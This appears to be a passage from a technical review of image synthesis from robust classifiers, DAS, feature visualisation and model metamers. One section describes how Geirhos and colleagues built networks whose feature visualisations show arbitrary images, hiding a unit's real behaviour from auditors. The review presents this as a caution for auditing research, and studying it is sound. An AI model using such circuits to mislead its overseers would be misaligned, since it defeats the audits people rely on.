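Their theory also bears on when to correct errors. If the flow can drive nearby images apart at a rate L, removing an error of size e at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1, lowers their bound on the final error by e·exp(L(1 − t)). With L = 2, a correction at the start lowers the bound about 7.4 times as much as the same correction at the end. If each correction removes the same fraction of the remaining error, the timing makes no difference. This is a bound for flow models, not a measurement of finishing passes, but it suggests that improving the early steps may help more than retouching the result.

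Yin and colleagues' dual adversarial training more than halved the ImageNet FID of a robust ResNet-50 without a second classifier, which removes some of the need for a finishing stage. A two-stage procedure would have to match or improve on this single, better-trained network.

### A direct test

A direct test would start with one set of pictures from a strongly robust ResNet-50, with a training budget of 3 and a synthesis budget of 40. Every kind of finishing pass would then start from these same pictures, so that all comparisons share the same seed, class and layout.

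| Second stage | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows whether finishing helps at all |
| The first classifier again | Controls for the extra steps |
| Another classifier with a training budget of 3 | Controls for bringing in a new network |
| Classifiers with training budgets of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 | Tests the proposal |
| Standard classifier | Tests whether the finisher needs any robustness |
| Ordinary sharpening filter | Controls for edge contrast |

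All the classifiers should have the same design and training photographs. Training each kind several times from different random weights would show whether a result depends on the particular network used. Each finisher needs its own best synthesis budget, perhaps chosen from 0.5, 1, 3 and 11 on a separate set of pictures, because a budget that suits a robust classifier may be far too large for a standard one. The filter should change the picture by the same ℓ2 distance as the pass it is compared with.

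Two further conditions would separate the effect of using two stages from the effect of using a weakly robust classifier. In the first, a weakly robust classifier would make the whole picture from the seed, with a budget of 43. If it did as well as the two-stage version, the strongly robust classifier would be unnecessary. In the second, the two classifiers would keep their budgets but swap their order.

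A pilot study would not require adversarial training. Ganz and Elad used a public ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3, and Rouhsedaghat and colleagues built on a public release for their budget of 0.05.

Choosing the measure is harder, because classifier gradients can influence both the IS and the FID through Inception. When Golan and colleagues refined 128 by 128 diffusion images with their robust joint model, the IS rose from 141 to 272, but precision rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. Replacing Inception with a robust network only partly helps. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) examines similarity measures based on CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions. Under attack, the accuracy of the ordinary measures fell to about 0%. Robust versions of one network design averaged between 16.5% and 29.2%, so they still failed most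 of the time.

The comparison should therefore rely on human judgement. People would see two versions of a picture in random order, without knowing which finisher made which, and choose the one that looks more like a photograph. For an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% at the 5% significance level, each comparison would need about 780 independent judgements. Asking separately which version shows more detail would help to distinguish added fur from added grain.

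The researchers could still use an automatic measure to screen the many combinations of classifier and budget. One candidate is the FID computed with features from a network trained without labels, because Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between learning methods. The researchers could check any such measure by running the finishing passes on real photographs that none of the classifiers were trained on. A real photograph cannot become more realistic, so if the altered photographs score better than the originals, the classifier's changes are improving the score without improving realism.

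The most important comparison is between finishing with a weakly robust classifier and running the first classifier for the same number of extra steps. The proposal would succeed if people preferred the images finished by the weakly robust classifier to both those made with the first classifier alone and the sharpened images.

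## Can coarse-to-fine optimisation replace adversarial training?

Two-stage generation needs at least one strongly robust classifier, and training one takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to keep an ordinary network and change how the program builds the picture. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (DAS), Fort and Whitaker (2025) write a picture as a sum of components at different resolutions, from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, and adjust the components until the picture matches a text. DAS controls scale directly, whereas robust training sorts patterns by their norm. DAS can produce recognisable pictures without adversarial training, but they score far worse than pictures from an adversarially trained network, and the method does not make the network more robust.

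### The objective

DAS uses CLIP models, which consist of an image encoder V and a text encoder T. The encoders turn an image and a text into lists of numbers of equal length. Training makes the list for an image similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for other captions (*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, 2024). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

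Starting from a plain grey image x₀, the program builds the picture as

x = x₀ + Σ up(P_r), summed over r = 1, 2, …, 224

where P_r is a small image of r by r pixels and "up" enlarges it to full size. It then looks for the components that

maximise E[ cos( V(A(x)), T(text) ) ] over all the P_r

A is a random alteration of the picture, and E is the average over these alterations and over the CLIP models, if there are several.

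The components contain about 11.3 million adjustable numbers, 75 times as many as the picture. The finest component alone could produce any picture, so the decomposition doesn't rule out any pictures and only changes which ones the optimisation tends to reach.

### Why coarse changes grow faster

Suppose a grey-scale picture has only four pixels and two components, one of 1×1 and one of 2×2. Each number in the 2×2 component controls one pixel, while the single number in the 1×1 component controls all four. The gradient for that number is therefore the sum of the four pixel gradients. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives:

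| Pixel | Gradient | Change from 2×2 component | Change from 1×1 component | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The 1×1 component increases the step's effect on average brightness from a rise of 0.1 to a rise of 0.5. Even the pixel with a negative gradient becomes brighter, but the differences between the pixels don't change. In a 224×224 picture, the 1×1 component alone would multiply the change in average brightness by about 50,000. A 28×28 component, in which each number controls an 8×8 block of pixels, would multiply changes that are uniform within each block by 64.

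The program updates all the components together at every step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) had already used the same decomposition this way in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and Fort and Whitaker also optimise all scales at once. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) describes DAS as coarse-to-fine. This is true only in that coarse patterns grow faster, since no stage finishes the coarse components before the fine ones begin.

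### Natural frequencies

Fort and Whitaker claim that their pictures keep the frequency statistics of natural images. In photographs, the power of a wave (the square of its strength) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture. Ordinary adversarial noise has too much power at high frequencies.

The decomposition may produce this spectrum by itself. Only components at least about 2f pixels wide can represent a wave with f cycles, and each such component of width r amplifies the wave by about (224/r)². For broad waves, these factors add up to roughly 224²/(2f). A wave with 4 cycles therefore grows about twice as fast as one with 8 and ends up with about four times the power, which matches the 1/f² rule. So even if the gradient were white noise, with equal power at every frequency, a single step would give the picture an approximately natural spectrum.

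Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the values in P_r fall approximately as 1/r, which fits this calculation. Static would produce the same decline, because each number in P_r receives the summed gradients of about (224/r)² pixels, and a sum of that many random values typically has a size proportional to 224/r. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes plain gradient steps and ignores the random alterations. Still, a natural spectrum is weak evidence that CLIP has learned what photographs look like. Running the same decomposition with random gradients would show how much of the spectrum comes from the network.

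### Random alterations and several models

Before each gradient calculation, the program shifts the picture by a random distance and adds random noise. The shifts work like jitter in feature visualisation. If a striped pattern repeats every 4 pixels, moving it by 2 pixels swaps its light and dark stripes, so a change that helps at one position may hurt at another.

Adding noise hides faint patterns, as in randomised smoothing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 when generating images from ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

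Using several models discourages patterns that work on only one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used seven classifiers at once for their ImageNet pictures, and DAS can use three CLIP models. This protection is incomplete because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

### What the pictures show

The ImageNet pictures took only 50 steps, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged that they looked like their target classes. They also asked GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced what eight of the pictures showed, and report that the answers were right in all eight cases. When they split the target probability between "geyser" and "lakeside", the picture combined the two. Optimising a painting of Isaac Newton towards the text "Albert Einstein" changed mainly the face.

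To see what each ingredient contributes, they made four pictures for one text about the University of Cambridge:

| Method | Result, as they describe it |
|---|---|
| Full-resolution component only | noise |
| Noise added during optimisation | a glimpse of structure |
| Random shifts added as well | interpretable shapes of buildings |
| All resolutions added as well | a completely interpretable picture |

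The third picture, made without the decomposition, already has recognisable buildings, so the decomposition improves the result but does not account for all of it. Fort and Whitaker added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the comparison includes no picture made with the decomposition but without noise and shifts. They also rely on example pictures to show the decomposition's effect and report neither an FID nor an IS.

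Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, 2026) give a reason to be careful when another AI model judges the pictures. They used DAS to study Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they optimised a picture until its activations in one layer pointed in nearly the same direction as those for the word. They did this for more than 100 concepts in seven layers, then asked GPT-5 what each picture showed.

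When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons in pictures made from the first layer. There are only four seasons, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. When the question didn't name the category, it reliably recognised only the animals. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 did. Some contained written words describing the concept instead of a picture of it.

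Their failures show that using many scales, random shifts and noise does not guarantee a recognisable picture. The layers may still have contained the relevant visual information without the optimisation finding it.

### Scores against an adversarially trained CLIP

D'Orazio and colleagues report the scores missing from the DAS paper, using 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Like DAS, their method leaves CLIP unchanged. CLIPAG, by Ganz and Elad, fine-tunes CLIP with adversarial training before optimising the picture.

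| Method | Network | FID (lower is better) | IS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel optimisation with random alterations | ordinary CLIP | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| DAS | one ordinary CLIP | 161.8 | 5.7 |
| DAS | three ordinary CLIPs | 121.6 | 8.36 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, random start | ordinary CLIP | 92.7 | 9.5 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, full method | ordinary CLIP | 72.5 | 9.5 |
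| CLIPAG | adversarially fine-tuned CLIP | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Latent diffusion | trained image generator | 23.3 | 20.03 |

With a single CLIP model, DAS had a slightly better IS than direct pixel optimisation but a worse FID. This gives no clear sign that the decomposition helps much, though the comparison does not isolate its effect because the two methods also differ in their alterations and other settings. DAS did better on both measures with three models.

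The adversarially fine-tuned model's FID was about a third of that of DAS with three models, and its IS was more than twice as high. On these scores, DAS does not replace adversarial training. It would be fairer to run the same optimisation on ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned versions of one CLIP model. D’Orazio and colleagues tried their own method on CLIPAG's network, but they show only example pictures of the results.

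D'Orazio and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its caption. Direct pixel optimisation scored highest, at 61.4, compared with 36.9 for DAS with three models and 34.7 for CLIPAG. They attribute the high score to overfitting, since these pictures had a poor FID and the lowest IS.

### A real coarse-to-fine schedule

D'Orazio and colleagues optimise from coarse to fine. They generate the image with a small network that turns each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The network's early layers mostly control low spatial frequencies, and its later layers control high ones. Over 400 steps, they gradually shift the highest learning rate from the early layers to the later ones, so colour appears first, then shape, then texture.

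On 1,000 captions, the full method had an FID of 107.1, and removing only the schedule raised it to 185.1. When all frequencies changed at once, stripes appeared almost immediately and remained. These results suggest that the timing of frequency changes can matter, even though DAS produces recognisable pictures without a schedule.

Two other results make the size of the effect uncertain. The results table labels one variant as lacking both the schedule and a step that adjusts the list of numbers representing the text to resemble an image's (FID 111.3). It labels another as lacking both the schedule and a term that pulls the picture towards real photographs (FID 119.7). If the labels are right, removing a second component reversed most of the harm from removing the schedule, which would be odd. The paper's discussion describes these two variants as lacking only the second component. If that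 description is right, the schedule would be the most important component tested.

The full method also gets help from outside CLIP, since it starts from a blurred version of a real picture whose caption resembles the text and uses real photographs to guide the later steps. The version with a random start does not use this help and still had a lower FID than DAS. However, it differs from DAS in both its schedule and how it represents the picture, so the comparison does not show which change lowered the FID.

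### A classifier that sees several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan developed the decomposition alongside a defence against adversarial examples. Their classifier receives four versions of each CIFAR image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and combines the predictions of several layers. They reported high robustness without adversarial training and proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret.

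The pictures seemed to support them. Starting from uniform grey, they took 400 gradient steps towards each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and displayed four results per class, which they judged easily recognisable. The same procedure gave noise with a standard classifier, and only suggestive patterns with the best adversarially trained classifier then available for CIFAR-100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its released code and tested it again. These are the accuracies under attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

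| Source of the figure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, best result without adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, using the original kind of test | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected evaluation | 11% | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated their figures from 100 test images per dataset. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but they did not test the larger, non-public models that produced the best original results.

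The first version of their evaluation contained an error that let the changes exceed the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, and the table gives the corrected results. Fort's own preliminary test of a stronger version of the defence found more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That is better than 14%, but a true value near 20% would be less than half of the original claim.

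Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the classifier, seeing a road in an image that originally showed a house and a mountain in one that originally showed the sea. Two images are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found interpretable changes in only some of their own examples. Ambiguous images probably explain only a small part of the defence's low score, because the best adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-100 kept an accuracy of 42.67% under attacks with the same budget.

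A classifier that produces recognisable pictures is therefore not necessarily robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged their classifier's pictures to be clearer than those from the adversarially trained classifier, yet their classifier appears to be much less robust. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

The classifier's design may explain how it can produce clear pictures without being robust. Each number in its 4×4 version of an image is roughly the average of a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the gradient through this version is nearly the same for every pixel in the block. Static therefore largely cancels and broad shapes remain, which makes a long series of steps more likely to produce something recognisable. But an attacker can still use the full-resolution version to make small changes that fool the classifier.

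## What does a recognisable picture prove about the features a model uses?

A clear picture is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, as the multi-resolution defence showed. But people usually draw other conclusions from such pictures, such as that the model has learned the pattern shown, that this pattern drives its decisions on photographs, that a standard model for the same task uses it too, or that the model sees as people do. Only the first of these comes close to following from the picture alone.

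### Has the model learned the pattern?

If the optimisation uses no image prior, everything in the picture comes from the network, the seed or the rules of the optimisation. Changing the seed helps to separate these sources. Engstrom and colleagues found that one unit of a robust network added the same kind of content to noise and to different photographs, so the network must have supplied it. The evidence is weaker when the seed already resembles the class, and weaker still when a GAN generates the picture.

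Someone also has to name the pattern, and the name may be wrong. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) showed features of a robust ResNet-50 to 14 machine-learning practitioners. Each practitioner looked at two groups of images. Ten could describe the features in both groups, and the other four could describe only one. In some of the difficult cases, a feature stood for two things at once, such as sky and wires.

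Photographs help people name the feature a unit detects. Singla and colleagues gave crowd workers the photographs that activated each unit most, heatmaps of the parts responsible, and versions of the photographs optimised to activate the unit further. The workers found the heatmaps most useful in 43% of 5,971 answers, the optimised pictures in 18%, and both in 32%. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about convolutional networks (CNNs) in the title of their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations*.

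### Does the pattern drive decisions on photographs?

Optimisation finds changes that would raise a score, which may differ from what usually raises it in photographs. Suppose a score is 5 times the strength of one pattern plus 1 times the strength of another, and the patterns are orthogonal and have the same norm. Following the gradient adds five times as much of the first pattern, so it dominates the picture. But if the first pattern's strength has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across photographs, and the second's has a standard deviation of 1, the first typically shifts the score by 0.05 and the second by 1. The second pattern then has the larger effect on the score of almost every photograph.

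A picture can still provide a hypothesis to test. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn zebras into horses with an ℓ∞-trained classifier, the results suggested that it associated "horse" with blue sky. Checking how often the classifier mistakes photographs of zebras under a blue sky for horses could show whether this association matters in practice or is one the classifier has learned but seldom uses.

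Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the picture has nothing to do with how a unit treats photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a standard ImageNet classifier, and two of its units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They trained a detector, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation, and combined the three roughly as follows:

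B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A responds to feathers exactly as F does. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like D. Visualising A therefore produces a picture of a donut, even though A ignores donuts in photographs.

The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because visualisation starts from noise and never reaches anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer and could make the visualisations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

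Their other method relies on visualisations activating a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so it needs no detector. Suppose photographs activate a filter by at most 10. An extra unit that outputs ReLU(activation − 10) stays at zero for every photograph, but contributes 50 when a visualisation reaches 60. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea, with a filter that pointed towards a picture of their choice, to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

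Even in these networks, the pictures show something the network contains, such as the donut unit or the Mona Lisa filter. They mislead only about how the unit behaves on photographs. The methods of deception also assume that someone can alter the network while the visualisation method stays fixed. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company hiding something from a regulator, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation. An auditor who started the visualisation from a photograph might get past the detector, at least for the first steps, but the deception that uses no detector would still work.

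Geirhos and colleagues next tested whether an unmodified Inception-V1 processes feature visualisations in the same way as photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. The researchers compared the rank order of the activations in each layer and scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

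The similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a cat visualisation was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since they respond to simple things such as edges and textures. But the visualisations also differed from photographs in layers that, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects.

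The experiment used a standard network and the regularised pictures of Olah and colleagues. Pictures from a robust network look more like photographs and might do better in the same comparison. Testing this would be useful and need few resources, although Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the test would not prove a method trustworthy.

### How much can a maximum reveal?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could predict about a unit from the images that activate it most and least. A small example shows the difficulty. Consider two units that look at two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

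f(x) = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

g(x) = 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so perfect visualisations of the two would be identical. But the image (1, 0) activates f by 0.9 and g by only 0.1, so we cannot tell from the pictures even whether an image will activate a unit strongly or weakly.

Geirhos and colleagues proved similar results for much broader kinds of function, including neural networks in general. For every such function, another has the same maximum and minimum but behaves differently elsewhere. Without further knowledge, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation.

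There is an exception relevant to robust networks. If a unit's activation is known to change slowly everywhere, images close to the maximum must also activate it strongly. If the activation runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, every image within 0.5/L of the maximum activates the unit by more than 0.5. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so guaranteeing this for a photograph at that distance from the maximum requires L to be below about 0.0038. But two 224 by 224 images are never more than 388 apart, so L must be at least 1/388, or 0.0026, for the activation to go from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore applies only to units whose activation changes almost evenly across the whole space of images, and adversarial training with a budget of 3 does not ensure that.

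These proofs rule out a guarantee, but the pictures can still be useful. The proofs cover the worst case over all possible functions and images, including static, and allow only one maximum and one minimum, whereas researchers usually care about photographs and can make many pictures from different seeds. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and always together with other methods, such as looking at real photographs.

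### Does the picture describe a standard model too?

Adversarial training changes what a network learns, so a picture from a robust network may show little of what a standard one uses. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, made this difference visible by generating images on which two classifiers disagree. Their program uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that draws what a text describes. With a sampling method that adds no further randomness, the final image depends only on the starting noise and on the numbers that represent the text. The program can therefore calculate how to adjust these inputs, instead of the pixels, to

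maximise p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to class y. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, so the search cannot succeed by adding adversarial static.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to two small vision transformers of the same design, one adversarially trained and one standard. They started with ordinary generated pictures of a class, most of which both networks recognised. For example, the robust network gave one koala picture 79% and the standard network gave it 96%. After optimisation, the robust network gave it 86% and the standard network 0%. The koala kept its shape, but its surface became smooth and cartoon-like. Pictures of cabbages, bears and dugongs changed similarly.

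The robust network evidently relies more on shape and the standard one more on texture, as earlier researchers had found. But Augustin and colleagues searched for disagreement between the two networks and showed it only on generated images, so their experiment does not measure how often the networks disagree on photographs.

Standard networks also appear to recognise much of what robust ones generate. Inception confidently classified the ImageNet pictures that Santurkar and colleagues had made with a robust classifier. However, a network can recognise a pattern without depending on it. Non-robust features also predict labels, and a standard network may rely on those most of the time. For this reason, when Singla and colleagues use a robust network to study a standard one, they treat the robust features as attributes of the data, which the standard network may or may not represent.

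### Does the model see as people do?

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network, even if the two look different. If a network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should see the same kind of object in the metamer and the photograph.

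Feather and colleagues made metamers by representation inversion, starting from noise and taking 24,000 gradient steps. They left out penalties on unnatural images because these would hide the differences they were looking for. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of two random images match each other, and the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same category.

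The experiments used metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear", "chair" and "truck". About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. On ordinary photographs, participants in an earlier laboratory version were right 89% of the time, and the online participants did at least as well.

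For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from the early stages but did progressively worse at later ones. At the last stages people were close to guessing, although the networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the original photographs. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images altered to make texture less useful.

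Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks. People recognised metamers from these networks significantly more often than metamers from standard networks, but the late-stage metamers were never as recognisable as photographs. Participants chose from only 16 categories, which made the task easier because even a badly distorted image can suggest the right answer. Robust training evidently brings a network closer to human vision but leaves a substantial gap.

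Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. Kaur et al. and Zhu et al. did get recognisable pictures from networks trained on noise, but their noise was much stronger than a random change with an ℓ2 norm of 3.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, a modest relationship could exist without reaching significance.

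Two variants of AlexNet give a clearer example. One blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other starts with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, mainly those from its middle stages. A network's design can change how recognisable its images are without changing its robustness, which fits the earlier finding about classifiers that work at several resolutions.

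Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to the other networks, while those from adversarially trained networks were recognised more often. How well other networks recognised a set of metamers closely predicted how well people would. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

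If so, matching several networks at once should help, because the image can then differ from the photograph only in ways that affect none of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes such an experiment. In most of its earlier tests, other networks had recognised fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers. With groups of convolutional networks, recognition stayed high at late stages, whether or not the networks were robust, but was rather low at early stages. When other networks recognised a group's metamers well, people could recognise them too. Standard networks may therefore share more with human vision than the noise-like metamers of any single one suggest.

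Passing the metamer test would not show that a network processes images as people do. Feather and colleagues note that a model that copied its input would pass, since its only metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself. The search for metamers may also miss some images that a network treats as equivalent.

### How can photographs test what the pictures suggest?

Singla and colleagues developed Barlow, a method that uses a robust network's features to find where a standard network makes mistakes on real photographs.

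1. Run the training photographs of one ImageNet class through a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3, and record its 2,048 features.
2. Record which of these photographs the standard ResNet-50 misclassifies.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about the mistakes.
4. Fit a small decision tree, which splits the photographs by whether a feature is above or below a threshold, to find groups with many mistakes.
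5. Use photographs, heatmaps and optimised pictures to work out what the chosen feature stands for.

The program can also group photographs by the label the standard network gave them, to study false alarms. Singla and colleagues report the error rate for each whole group and for the photographs in which the feature is weak. The rates for the remaining photographs follow from these.

| Photographs | Feature | All | Feature weak | Feature strong |
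|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label "purse" | buckle | 31% wrong | 42% wrong | 21% wrong |
| Classified as "Rhodesian ridgeback" | dog collar | 21% wrong | 32% wrong | 16% wrong |

The standard network was wrong about twice as often on purses with a weak buckle feature. Each class has roughly 1,300 training photographs, so this gap is about eight standard errors, too large to have arisen by chance from searching through 2,048 features. A ridgeback is a breed of dog, and a collar is not part of the dog, so the second result suggests that the network uses something in the scene that merely tends to appear with the breed.

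Using the correct labels and a single split, Singla and colleagues found a group of images with many mistakes and an error rate at least 10 percentage points above average in 59.6% of the 1,000 classes. With up to three splits in a row, the share rose to 90.0%. When they analysed a robust ResNet-50 instead, a single split was enough in 97.7% of classes. The features may describe the robust network better, but that network also made more mistakes, which makes such groups easier to find.

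Barlow uses real photographs to check the suspicion, but it tests only for a correlation, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Purses without a visible buckle may also be smaller, partly hidden or of an unusual kind. To test whether the buckle itself matters, one could erase the buckles from photographs and, as a control, erase patches of the same size elsewhere.

Augustin and colleagues studied generated pictures first and then real ones. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which can classify an image by finding the class name that best matches it. They optimised pictures to make the two models disagree. CLIP mislabelled the resulting pictures of waffles ("waffle iron"), stone bridges ("steel arch bridge"), spoons on wooden tables ("wooden spoon") and bars in space ("space bar"). It seemed to respond to the separate words in a class name.

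They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the internet, for real pictures of these things. CLIP made the same kinds of mistake on the examples they show. For instance, it gave two pictures of waffles a probability of almost 100% for "waffle iron", while the ordinary classifier gave them 18% and 2%. A few chosen examples cannot show how common a mistake is, but Augustin and colleagues also report that CLIP labelled 14% of the ImageNet test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

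They also used the diffusion model to edit photographs. Earlier researchers had identified a neuron in a ResNet-50 that seemed to respond to the background in pictures of fiddler crabs. Augustin and colleagues raised or lowered its activation while trying to leave the crab unchanged. For comparison, they included the feature attack, which raises the neuron by changing pixels directly. These are the results for one photograph:

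| Image | Activation of the neuron | Probability of "fiddler crab" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.24 | 93% |
| Neuron lowered with the diffusion model | 0.02 | 4% |
| Neuron raised with the diffusion model | 5.74 | 99% |
| Neuron raised by the feature attack | 9.76 | 0% |

Lowering the activation removed the sand, and the classifier no longer recognised the crab. This is better evidence than a picture of sand that the background affects the decision, because the edit starts from a photograph and its effect is measured. The feature attack activated the neuron most, but its artificial patterns reduced the probability of the class to zero. But for two photographs of prairie chickens and a neuron for dry grass, the attack changed the probability from 87% to 62% and from 57% to 80%.

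The diffusion model has drawbacks too, because it can produce only what it has learned to generate and may alter more than the sand. Holding the neuron at zero while the network classifies unaltered photographs would avoid both problems and show how much the neuron contributes.

Augustin and colleagues also tested whether background alone could raise the probability of a class. In photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased a combination of features that earlier research had linked to "great white shark". The water changed, but no part of a shark appeared and the original subjects remained visible. The probability of "great white shark" still rose from 2% to 29% for the fireboat and from 9% to 41% for the alligator.
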